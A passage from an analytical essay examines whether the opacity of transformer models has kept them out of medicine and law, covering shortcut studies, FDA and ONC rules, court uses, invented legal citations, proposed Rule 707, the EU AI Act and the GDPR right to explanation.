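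In *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026) measured how strongly the hospital influences a model's representation of each image patch. For a tumour patch from hospital A, for example, they compared how close its representation was to those of tumour patches from other hospitals and to those of healthy patches from hospital A. If the healthy patches are closer, the hospital influences the representation more than the disease does, and a classifier built on the model could easily make a mistake. On one large set of images, the hospital had more influence than the disease for 23% of patches with CONCH, 65% with UNI and 91% with Phikon. All 20 models they tested had this problem.

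An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed these differences. CONCH and another model, Hibou-L, distinguished tumours from normal tissue with about 97% accuracy, but for Hibou-L the hospital of origin outweighed the disease in 99% of patches. Grisi and colleagues also found that models with better typical results on their measure lost less performance to shortcuts.

The pathology studies support the worry about hidden errors in transformers. They also show that researchers can measure this kind of risk, and sometimes reduce it, without being able to explain individual outputs. Kömen and colleagues found that choosing a more robust model and then correcting its numbers considerably reduced the risk of serious errors but did not eliminate it. But both teams needed access to the numbers inside the models.

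### Liability and consent

Hidden shortcuts can also affect who is legally at fault when a patient is harmed. Suppose an X-ray model misses a case of pneumonia, the doctor relies on it and the patient is harmed. In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether someone failed to take reasonable care and whether that failure caused the harm. If the model relied on lettering on the X-rays, the developer may be at fault for its choice of training data. If the hospital used the model with a scanner that the developer had warned against, the hospital may be at fault. If any competent radiologist would have seen the pneumonia, the doctor may be at fault for deferring to the model.

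Opacity makes it harder to find out which of these happened. A hospital that cannot predict who will be held responsible has a good reason not to buy the system. But an expert witness does not always need to understand the whole model. If the hospital has kept a copy, the expert can remove the lettering from the X-ray and run it through the model again. Records of external validation can show what the developer knew, and a contract can settle in advance who pays for certain kinds of failure.

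More transparency could even increase a doctor's liability. If a doctor saw a map that highlighted only the corner of the X-ray and followed the model's advice anyway, that decision might be harder to defend than if the doctor had seen no map.

Opacity can also undermine informed consent. Doctors generally have to tell patients about the main risks and benefits of a treatment and about the alternatives. If a model contributed to a diagnosis, the doctor may be unable to say why it gave that result. The doctor might assume that the model found signs of infection in the lungs, and tell the patient so, when it had instead recognised which hospital the image came from. The patient would then agree to treatment based on a plausible but false explanation of the model's result.

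The doctor can still tell the patient that a model was involved, how often it is wrong and what other evidence supports the diagnosis. That may be enough for many patients to make a decision. But the error rate has to come from similar patients. A patient in Indiana who was told only that Zech and colleagues' network scored 0.931 at the hospitals it was trained on would trust it too much.

### What the FDA has authorised

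Despite these problems, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised many AI devices. Its public list had 1,614 entries after an update on 4 September 2026, according to the technology company IntuitionLabs. The FDA says the list is not comprehensive, because it finds devices by looking for AI-related terms in public documents. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that the agency authorised 331 AI devices in 2025, more than in any previous year.

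None of these counts separates transformers from other models. In 2025, the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that use foundation models, including large language models. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) states that, as of September 2026, no FDA-authorised device used generative AI or a large language model. Some of the devices may still contain transformers, since a vision transformer that only labels an X-ray as normal or abnormal is not generative AI.

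Opacity is unlikely to be the whole reason that language models are absent from the list. Radiology accounts for most of the list, and The Medical Futurist attributes this to how well deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) works on images. Those networks are opaque too, as the X-ray studies show, yet the FDA has authorised devices that use them. Language models may be more opaque because they are usually much larger, but they also differ from image classifiers in other ways that matter to a regulator.

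In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the difficulties it raises. Users can ask such a device almost anything, its outputs vary, and the manufacturer may later change the underlying model or its instructions. A conversation can also move from general information to telling a patient what to do. These features make it hard to define the device's purpose and test whether it performs well, and a full explanation of one answer would not solve that problem.

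According to Mondaq, the FDA is considering an evaluation similar to how physicians are assessed and credentialed. That would fit Lipton's observation that humans are not transparent either, since hospitals accept doctors based on their training, examinations and record. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards.

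A device can be authorised without proof that it helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) searched trial registers and published research for evidence on every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 devices were linked to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time. Studies of three devices had measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital. The search may have missed some trials, but the gap between the number of devices cleared and the number tested is very large.

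Part of the reason is that most devices go through the FDA's 510(k) process. As TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* explains, a company using this process must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. It can do that without showing that patients live longer or recover faster. According to the same report, industry led 32 of the 34 trials, and most of these focused on accuracy. The FDA's list is therefore good evidence that opacity does not prevent authorisation, but weak evidence that opaque devices are safe.

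### Paperwork, advice and autonomous decisions

The list also leaves out many of the ways doctors use language models. Note-taking software turns a recording of a visit into a draft for the patient's record. Other tools search the medical literature and answer a doctor's question with links to papers. Developers generally offer such products without FDA authorisation as medical devices, so the number of authorised devices is a poor measure of how common these tools are.

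Opacity matters less for some of these tasks than for others. If a draft note lists chest pain that the patient never mentioned, a doctor who was at the visit can correct it without knowing why the model made the mistake. But the doctor has to read the note carefully, and a missing symptom is easier to overlook than an invented one. In a literature search, the doctor can open the cited paper but may not notice that the model left out a better one.

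Advice about a particular patient carries more risk, because the doctor may not know the right answer. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, tested a language model that gave such advice during ordinary visits. The model checked what clinicians entered in the patient's record and warned them about possible mistakes, but the clinicians made the decisions. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of visits found fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment among clinicians who had the tool. The study did not show that patients recovered better, and OpenAI had an interest in the result because it supplied the model. The study still shows that clinicians can use an opaque transformer in routine care. They could check a warning against the patient's record and their own knowledge, even though nobody could trace the computation behind it.

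If a model prescribes a drug and no clinician reviews the prescription, a hidden shortcut in the model can harm the patient directly. Under the framework in the FDA's discussion paper, as Mondaq describes it, a device's level of risk would depend on how autonomous it is and how much harm a wrong output could do, ranging from a system that only reports a risk score to one that prescribes medication. The case for keeping opaque models out of medicine is much stronger for a system that acts autonomously than for one that drafts a note.

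### Why hospitals hold back

Where hospitals do avoid AI, opacity is only one possible reason. In a 2021 interview with the University of Washington's Allen School, DeGrave said it was safe to assume that the COVID-19 models he had studied were rarely or never used clinically. He said doctors usually relied on a laboratory test instead, and hospitals worried about liability were unlikely to trust a relatively untested system. He was giving his own judgement rather than reporting a survey of hospitals, and the models were convolutional networks rather than transformers.

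The pattern of authorisations also fits other explanations better than opacity does. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study which found that growth had been concentrated in specialties that use many images, while many other busy specialties had few devices. If opacity were the main barrier, it would be unclear why radiology, whose image models are opaque, is so far ahead. Radiology is more likely ahead because it already has large collections of digital images and narrow tasks that developers can test.

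Weak evidence would remain a problem even if researchers could explain every model output. Lunde blames the shortage of good trials on financial incentives, reliance on similarity to earlier devices and the difficulty of running trials in several hospitals. A fully transparent model could still be expensive, work badly with a hospital's record system or fail to improve patients' health.

Opacity can make some of these barriers worse. Nobody can rule out shortcuts by inspecting a model, so a hospital needs more evidence from its own patients before relying on it, and collecting that evidence costs money. Not knowing what caused an error also adds to worries about liability. Mondal and Jagtap list opacity alongside robustness, fairness and reliable estimates of uncertainty. They also write that transformers already assist in medical diagnosis.

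Kömen and colleagues write that major diagnostic errors caused by non-robust pathology models prevent safe clinical adoption. A hospital that rejected a model because of such measured errors could reasonably accept a more robust one, even if nobody understood it any better.

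## Has opacity kept transformers out of law?

One might expect opacity to be a bigger obstacle in a courtroom than in a hospital, because a judge who sends someone to prison has to say why. In US federal courts, for example, a statute requires the judge to state the reasons for a sentence in open court. A doctor, by contrast, can prescribe a drug that works in trials even if nobody knows how it works.

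A judge's reasons show which fact or rule decided a case, so the losing party can contest the decision. They also let a higher court check whether the judge applied the right law to facts that the evidence supports. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, courts also follow earlier decisions, which they can do only if they know the grounds for each one. For example, if a court orders a landlord to return a tenant's deposit because the landlord missed a legal deadline, the ruling will help every tenant whose landlord misses the same deadline. It would help far fewer tenants if the court's reason were that this landlord lied about the damage.

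Government agencies have a similar duty. In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Deeks (2019) considers an agency that uses a machine-learning model to predict how a chemical affects health. If someone challenged a rule based on that prediction in court, the agency might have to disclose what data and type of model it used, how often the model is wrong, and possibly how the model reached its prediction. Scholars disagree about how much courts need to know. Deeks reports that Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can generally satisfy a court by showing that the model performs as intended and serves a justified goal. Citron worries that judges cannot properly review a decision if they cannot see the rules behind it.

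The duty to give reasons has exceptions. Juries in England and the United States usually give no reasons when they convict people of serious crimes.

### Written reasons and the process behind them

The reasons in a judgment are written down, so a lawyer can check whether the judgment describes the statute correctly, whether the evidence supports the facts and whether the conclusion follows. These checks work the same way whether a judge, a clerk or a transformer wrote the text.

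Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, wrote in 1929 that he often waited for a hunch about the right outcome and worked out the legal justification afterwards. An appeal court reviewing such a judgment would look at the justification and ignore the hunch. If only the justification matters, a judge could use an opaque transformer to draft a judgment, provided that the judge checked the reasons and agreed with them.

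The main objection is that the reasons decision-makers give should be the ones they acted on, and courts sometimes enforce this. In 2019, the US Supreme Court blocked the government's plan to add a citizenship question to the census because the government's explanation, that the data would help enforce voting rights, seemed contrived. The plan might have survived if the stated reason had been genuine.

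A transformer could create this problem without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a model recommends refusing an asylum claim because it has learned to associate the applicant's country with refusals, but the reasons it writes cite two inconsistencies in the applicant's testimony. The inconsistencies are real and are legal grounds for refusal, so a check of the written reasons finds nothing wrong. The applicant would then spend the appeal explaining the inconsistencies, even though the recommendation was based on their country. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the reasons would be plausible but not faithful.

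This objection is stronger against a model that recommends decisions than against one that only drafts them. A judge who has already decided the case can tell the model which reasons to write up, but one who sees a recommendation first may follow it, a tendency known as automation bias. The ruling may then rest on the model's hidden reason. Deeks suggests that judges may question a recommendation more if they also see an explanation for it.

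Models do have one advantage over human judges here, because people can rerun them with different facts. A judge can't decide a case afresh with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision. Deeks gives the example of checking whether a defendant's risk rating would change if the defendant were ten years older or had one fewer arrest. In the asylum case, a lawyer could change only the country, but would need access to the version of the model that produced the recommendation.

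### State v. Loomis

Much of the argument about opaque algorithms in court goes back to *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision. The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had seen that COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend, rated him as high risk. Loomis argued that this use of COMPAS violated his right to due process, partly because he could not assess the program's accuracy.

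The court upheld his sentence but required future reports with COMPAS scores to warn judges about the program's limitations. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote separately that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was "a significant problem". She noted that the judges had repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the program worked and received few answers.

COMPAS, which was in use before transformers existed, was opaque because the company that sold it treated its method as a trade secret. This is the first of Burrell's three kinds of opacity. Deeks notes that such secrecy prevents judges and defendants from finding out exactly how tools like COMPAS work. But a court can order a company to disclose its method and restrict who may see it. Some jurisdictions have avoided the problem by choosing public tools. Deeks reports that about forty had adopted or were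 introducing the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial release decisions whose risk factors and formula anyone can read.

Publishing a transformer's parameters would help a defendant much less, since even experts cannot tell from them why the model produced a given output. *Loomis* is therefore weak evidence about the opacity specific to large neural networks. It is better evidence of how courts respond to opacity in general, since the Wisconsin court allowed an opaque tool and added a warning. Abrahamson's complaint would be even harder to answer if the tool were a transformer.

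Outsiders also tested COMPAS despite the secrecy. Deeks cites a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, who found that people with no expertise in criminal justice predicted reoffending about as accurately and fairly as the program did. A defence lawyer could use that result to challenge a score without seeing the formula.

### Predicting the outcomes of cases

Researchers have trained transformers to predict how courts will decide. Most have used models from the BERT family, which produce a label such as "violation" or "no violation" without written reasons. Because there is no argument to check, researchers have tested whether the models rely on facts that lawyers consider relevant.

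Many of these experiments use judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, which set out the facts in numbered paragraphs. In 2021, Chalkidis and colleagues trained BERT-type models to predict which human rights an applicant claimed a country had violated, and to select the paragraphs that supported the prediction. They compared these selections with the paragraphs the court had cited and, for a smaller set of cases, with those a legal expert had marked. Selecting the paragraphs was very hard for the models, and the researchers concluded that there was much room for improvement.

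Santosh and colleagues (2022) found that BERT-type models trained on the same court's cases could rely on signals that helped with prediction but had no legal relevance, much as the chest X-ray networks had relied on signs of the hospital. A model might learn, for example, that certain countries lose more often. Legal experts helped the team identify such signals, and the researchers then trained the models not to use them. The passages that most influenced the retrained models' predictions matched the experts' choices better than before.

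Studies of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court suggest something similar. In 2024, Baumgartner and colleagues asked legal experts to mark the passages that supported or opposed each outcome in a set of German, French and Italian judgments. They removed passages to see how the predictions of several BERT-type models changed. Models that predicted outcomes better did not necessarily rely more on the passages the experts had marked. The researchers also inserted the names of different lower courts into the same case and found that this could influence the prediction, though it is hard to see why coming from a particular court should make a case stronger.

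Two specialists in human rights law agreed only weakly with each other when Xu and colleagues (2023) asked them to mark the important passages in European Court of Human Rights cases. A model that departs from one lawyer's choices may therefore still be relying on something another lawyer would accept. Agreement with lawyers also mainly tests plausibility. The Swiss experiments provide better evidence about the models themselves, because the researchers changed the text and measured the effect.

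All these experiments probably make prediction look easier than it would be in practice. The models used the court's own summary of the facts from its judgment, and judges may emphasise facts that fit their conclusion. BERT-type models are also much smaller than current language models, which may rely on different information. But the shortcuts show that a model can predict many outcomes correctly using information that no court could give as a reason. This is less of a problem for a lawyer advising a client on whether to settle, since the client mainly wants to know the odds.

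### Invented citations

Guruprakash and Krithika describe opacity as a real barrier to using generative models in healthcare. For law, they warn instead that a model may invent a court case.

The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such incidents, *AI Hallucination Cases*. The best-known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline and the court questioned the citations, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to every judge falsely named on one of the decisions.

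Such cases have since become common. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that Charlotin's count had risen from 149 in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December. By 17 May 2026 it was 1,455. The software vendor Vaquill gives 2,184 for 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. These figures imply about three new cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day since then.

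The database mostly includes cases where the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it misses cases where nobody noticed. It also includes cases involving people who represented themselves. The count cannot show what share of legal documents contain such errors, because nobody knows how many people write them with AI. But it shows that opacity has not stopped lawyers from using language models, even for court filings.

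Specialised research tools let the language model search a database of real cases, which makes these errors less likely but does not eliminate them. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Magesh and colleagues (2025) found error rates of 17% to 33% for such tools, counting an answer as an error if it was false or if the source it cited did not support it. Many of the errors therefore did not involve invented cases. The tests date from 2024 and the products have changed since, but UNC Law Library cites a 2026 US appeals court decision, *United States v. Farris*, as a more recent example.

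Rates like these make checking essential. If each answer had a 17% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have about a 16% chance of getting ten answers without errors. If the error rate were 33%, that chance would be about 2%.

Unreliability is the main cause of the invented citations. The lawyers in *Mata* could have found the mistake by looking up the cases, without knowing how ChatGPT works internally. Even a perfect explanation of why the model invented the cases would not have made the citations valid. UNC Law Library describes how one US state responded by changing its court rules to require verification that the authorities cited in filings exist and that the citations are accurate. The rule does not require anyone to explain the model.

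Opacity still makes the model's errors take longer to find. An invented citation looks like a real one, and because users cannot see how the model produced either, they have to check both. Finding out that a case does not exist takes a minute, but finding out that a real case does not support the argument may take an hour, since someone has to read it. If the model leaves out a decision that would have won the case, there is no citation to check, so a lawyer can find the mistake only by repeating the research. That removes much of the benefit of using the model.

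### How judges use transformers

Some judges have used language models openly. In 2024, US appeals court judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT and another chatbot about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute, and described the experiment in a separate opinion. He did not need to know how the chatbots worked, because readers could compare their answers with dictionaries and judge his argument.

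Judges are exposed to the same errors as lawyers. In 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders containing serious mistakes and later said that staff members had used AI to prepare the orders. When the mistakes are in a judge's order, the losing party may have to find them and pay for an appeal.

Guidance for judges in England and Wales allows them to use AI for tasks such as summarising documents but advises against relying on it for legal analysis. It also makes judges personally responsible for anything they issue in their name. This fits the view that written reasons are what count, because the guidance requires judges to stand behind the text, not to explain the model. This approach works only if judges check what they sign.

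Courts are also starting to ask expert witnesses to disclose their use of AI. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports one such instruction, which follows a recommendation by the UK's Civil Justice Council. The law firm Baker Botts reports in *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) that only a handful of US courts have considered how much of an expert's prompts and other AI-related work can become part of the court record. Disclosure shows the other side where to look for mistakes, but it doesn't make the model any less opaque.

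Arbitration, in which the parties agree to have someone other than a court settle their dispute, has gone further. In 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system analyses the claims and drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. Arbitration is a natural place to try this because arbitrators have a weaker duty to give reasons than judges do. The parties choose the process, they can often agree to a decision without reasons, and the decision does not bind later courts.

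### AI output as evidence

Transformers can also affect a case through the evidence. In US federal courts, if an expert witness relies on an AI tool, Rule 702 already requires whoever calls the expert to show that the testimony is based on enough facts and applies reliable methods properly. But a witness with no expertise might also report a model's output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) summarises a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

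Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would close this gap by applying the same standards to AI output that a party presents without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, revised the draft in May 2026. Under the new version, the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, and a court could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances.

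Under the committee's draft note, the judge should usually find that a party relying on a system nobody can explain has not shown that the method is reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and by proving, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate. The judge should also consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case and whether anyone tested the system in similar circumstances.

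Under the draft, opacity is therefore a strong reason to exclude evidence, but good test results can outweigh it. The weakest part of Amodei's argument is his assumption that people cannot bound a system's errors without understanding it, whereas the committee thinks testing can sometimes be enough. The committee is still concerned that nobody can cross-examine a model, and suggests that judges tell jurors not to assume evidence is reliable just because a machine produced it.

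The rule may never take effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published an earlier version in August 2025, then held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. A few commenters thought it was too early for a rule, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports concerns that the need for costly experts would favour wealthier parties, and that the rule might cover evidence that courts already routinely accept, such as surveillance footage.

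In May 2026, the committee decided to consult specialists in AI and law before moving the proposal forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was then more than three years from taking effect. When the specialists met the committee on 15 October, Baker Botts reports, they struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* has since reported that officials are getting closer to shelving the project. For now, the main federal proposal to make opacity a reason to exclude this kind of evidence has stalled, largely over its scope, cost and whether anyone needs it yet.

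## What explanations do existing rules demand?

Amodei's remark that opacity is a legal blocker for mortgage assessments can be checked against statutes, regulations and court rulings. Several of them require an explanation. It may be owed to a doctor who uses the software, a hospital that buys it or an applicant whom a lender has refused, and each needs to know something different.

### The FDA's test for software that advises doctors

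In 2016, the US Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals from medical device regulation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exemption. The guidance is not binding, but it shows developers which products the agency intends to regulate.

Software must meet four criteria to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart monitor trace. It must work with medical information of the kind doctors discuss with each other or with patients. It must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software.

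A vision transformer that reads X-rays fails the rule on images, however well its developer can explain it. A language model that reads written notes could pass, so for these models a great deal depends on independent review. The FDA recommends that developers provide:

- the software's purpose, including which professionals should use it and for which patients
- the medical information it needs, with instructions on how to obtain that information, why it matters and how good it has to be
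- a plain-language description of the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including anything missing or unexpected in the record

Nothing on this list requires anyone to trace a model's computation. The FDA even names machine learning as one of the general methods a developer might describe.

In one of the FDA's examples, a program ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It passes because the doctor gets the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength, and a note of which studies best match the patient. In another example, a program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it fails because the doctor cannot open the full reports or see which studies were the closest match. The two programs could use identical algorithms, because the difference is in the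 evidence they show the doctor.

Software for urgent decisions fails the review criterion automatically. The FDA reasons that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, and that automation bias gets worse when people must act quickly. A program that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm is therefore a device. So is one that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours, although a program that estimates a patient's longer-term risk may escape regulation. Even a completely transparent model would fail, because the obstacle is the doctor's lack of time. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), points out that the FDA still has not defined when a decision counts as time-critical.

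### A language model that suggests an antibiotic

One FDA example is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. Software that names a single treatment would normally fail the criterion that it support decisions without directing them. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

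Suppose a company builds a language model that does this for adults with bladder infections. The company can easily describe the intended use by saying that the tool is for doctors in ordinary clinics and that they should not use it for patients who may have sepsis, whose treatment cannot wait.

The inputs are harder to describe. If the model reads the patient's whole record, any phrase in it could affect the recommendation. In one FDA example, a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram fails the requirement partly because doctors cannot tell what information it takes from the record. The company could avoid this problem by giving the model a short form instead, with fields for symptoms, allergies, kidney function, hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The company could then list every fact the model receives about the patient, even if it did not know how the model uses them.

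The company also has to describe its data. Developers of the mammogram program say they trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but this isn't enough for the FDA. Doctors also need to know whether the developers kept the training and test cases separate, and how the cases varied by site, breast density and ethnicity. A company that builds its antibiotic tool on another firm's closed model may not know what text that model was trained on. It can still test the finished tool on patients and publish the results, but it may not be able to rule out that some of the test cases were in the model's training data.

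The remaining item is the information about the individual patient. Suppose the model's suggestion is nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic for bladder infections. The output displays the relevant passage of a treatment guideline, a note that the patient's kidneys work well enough for the drug and a warning that the allergy field is blank. The doctor doesn't need to know anything about attention heads to read the guideline, ask about allergies and decide whether the suggestion makes sense.

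Whether this satisfies the FDA depends on what "basis" means. If it means the evidence for a recommendation, the antibiotic tool could qualify even though nobody understands its internals. But "basis" could also mean whatever caused the model to make the recommendation. The model might have suggested nitrofurantoin because doctors in its training data usually prescribed it, and cited the guideline only afterwards, in which case the doctor's check would find nothing wrong.

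The guidance offers some support for both readings. In the chemotherapy example, the doctor mainly needs the studies. But the mammogram program fails partly because doctors are not told which key variables influenced its recommendations, which is a question about causes. The company could try to answer it by changing one field at a time and recording when the recommendation changes. The FDA also accepts other approaches that allow independent review. Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance does not cover, so developers of language models have little direction.

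The FDA's test gives developers a reason to explain their software, since a good explanation can spare them device regulation. But it does not require an explanation for AI to be used in medicine. A tool that fails the test can still reach patients if its developer meets the rules for medical devices, as the makers of opaque radiology software already do.

### Model cards for hospital software

Hospitals need different information than doctors do, because they choose software before any particular patient arrives. A model card is a short document that describes what a model is for, how its developers trained it and how well it performs. For a time, US rules required something similar for much of the predictive software in hospitals.

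The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies products such as electronic health records. Hospitals need certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. In a rule known as HTI-1, ONC (2024) revised its certification criteria for software that supports decisions. Covington explains in *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) that developers had to provide detailed information about any predictive tool, including AI, that they supplied as part of certified software. They had to describe matters such as the tool's intended use, training data, known risks and any external validation.

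A transformer could meet this requirement without anyone understanding its internals, since the developer only had to describe how it had built and tested the model. That description could still be useful. For example, a hospital in Indiana would want to know that Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network did worse there than at the hospitals that supplied its training data, and it could not learn this from a few outputs.

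In December 2025, ONC proposed a rule, HTI-5, that would abolish the model card requirement. According to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation*, the agency cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, the cost to developers, and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The health department expects HTI-5 to save more than $1.5 billion, though model cards account for only part of that.

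The argument about clinical utility has some force, because model cards can't protect anyone if nobody reads them. But studies of doctors at work may be the wrong test. The people most likely to use a model card are the hospital staff who select and monitor software, and such studies would not record the bad purchases they avoid. HTI-1 was also less than two years old when ONC proposed the change, so there had been little time to collect evidence either way.

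The other argument for keeping the requirement is that it gives small hospitals the same information as large ones. A large hospital group can demand test results in its contract, but a small rural hospital with less bargaining power may have to accept what the vendor offers.

ONC has now finalised the change. It had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria, and National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* reports that many commenters objected. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes only 14. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) confirms that it still ends the model card requirement, along with a duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. Once the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, hospitals will depend mainly on their contracts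 and, for some products, on FDA requirements. National Law Review adds that developers should also consider laws against discrimination.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Union is moving in the other direction, though more slowly than it planned. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many medical devices, systems that assess people's creditworthiness, and tools that help judges research the law or apply it to the facts of a case.

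Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The European Parliament (2026) gives the reason as the need to have technical standards and support in place first. There are now two start dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act | Tools for judges, credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
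| AI in products that EU safety law already covers | Medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough for the organisation using it, such as a hospital, bank or court, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. The instructions must include information that helps to explain an output only "where applicable".

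Under Article 14, the people who supervise the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The Act mentions interpretation tools, but only those that are available.

A transformer could probably satisfy both articles while remaining opaque. "Interpret" may only mean knowing that a score of 0.8 stands for an 80% chance of disease and that the model is less accurate for children. A stricter reading that requires doctors to know why a particular patient scored 0.8 would exclude most large models. The phrases "where applicable" and "available" suggest that legislators did not intend the stricter reading, but courts have not yet decided.

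Article 86 lets a person ask for a clear and meaningful explanation when an organisation relies on a high-risk system for a decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The explanation must cover the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. The organisation could often give this explanation without understanding the model. For example, a bank might say that its system rated an applicant as high risk, and that a loan officer then refused the loan because of the rating and two missed payments. But if the officer simply followed the rating, the applicant would not learn much from being told that the model rated them as high risk.

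The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act covers only systems listed in Annex III. Most medical devices aren't on that list, although emergency triage systems are. If an X-ray model missed a patient's cancer, the patient would usually have no right to an explanation. Someone who lost a court case in which the judge used a listed AI tool would have the right, but would normally receive a reasoned judgment anyway. The start date is slightly uncertain because Article 86 is in a different part of the Act from the postponed duties, but refers to a category of systems whose rules do not apply until December 2027.

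### Automated decisions and the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an older EU law, already gives people a stronger right. Anyone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this was a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

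The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. When she asked why, the firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment.

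An expert appointed by an Austrian court thought the firm should disclose the formula and the value it had assigned to the woman for each factor. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex its system was, the firm had to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" in a way that let her understand which of her personal data it had used and how.

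The judgment does not describe the firm's model in detail, but the expert's request suggests it was a scoring formula far simpler than a transformer. The principles still apply to transformers. Publishing all of a language model's parameters would not satisfy the court, nor would a printout of its calculations. The words "actually applied" also rule out a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model produced its output.

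The court suggested that it might be enough of an explanation to tell people to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. A company can find this out without looking inside its model. Suppose a transformer rejects a loan application from someone who earns €1,800 a month. The lender reruns the application with higher incomes and finds that the model approves it at €2,100. Once told this, the applicant knows what to contest or change.

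This method can give an explanation that is true but incomplete. A lender may report that the model would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been different, but omit that a different postcode would also have led to approval. The postcode may be the fact that the applicant would most want to challenge. The lender cannot test every combination of changes, so it has to choose which ones to try. With a language model, it also has to make sure that the result does not depend on the wording of the prompt or the random sampling of tokens.

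The court also ruled that a company claiming part of an explanation as a trade secret must give that part to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the individual's. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Eric Loomis, who could not find out how COMPAS worked, might have fared better under this approach.

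The GDPR right to an explanation applies only to decisions "based solely on automated processing". It does not cover the decision of a doctor who considers a model's advice and then decides independently. But companies cannot always avoid the rule by having a human make the final decision. In the *SCHUFA* case in 2023, the EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

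### US credit law and the mortgage example

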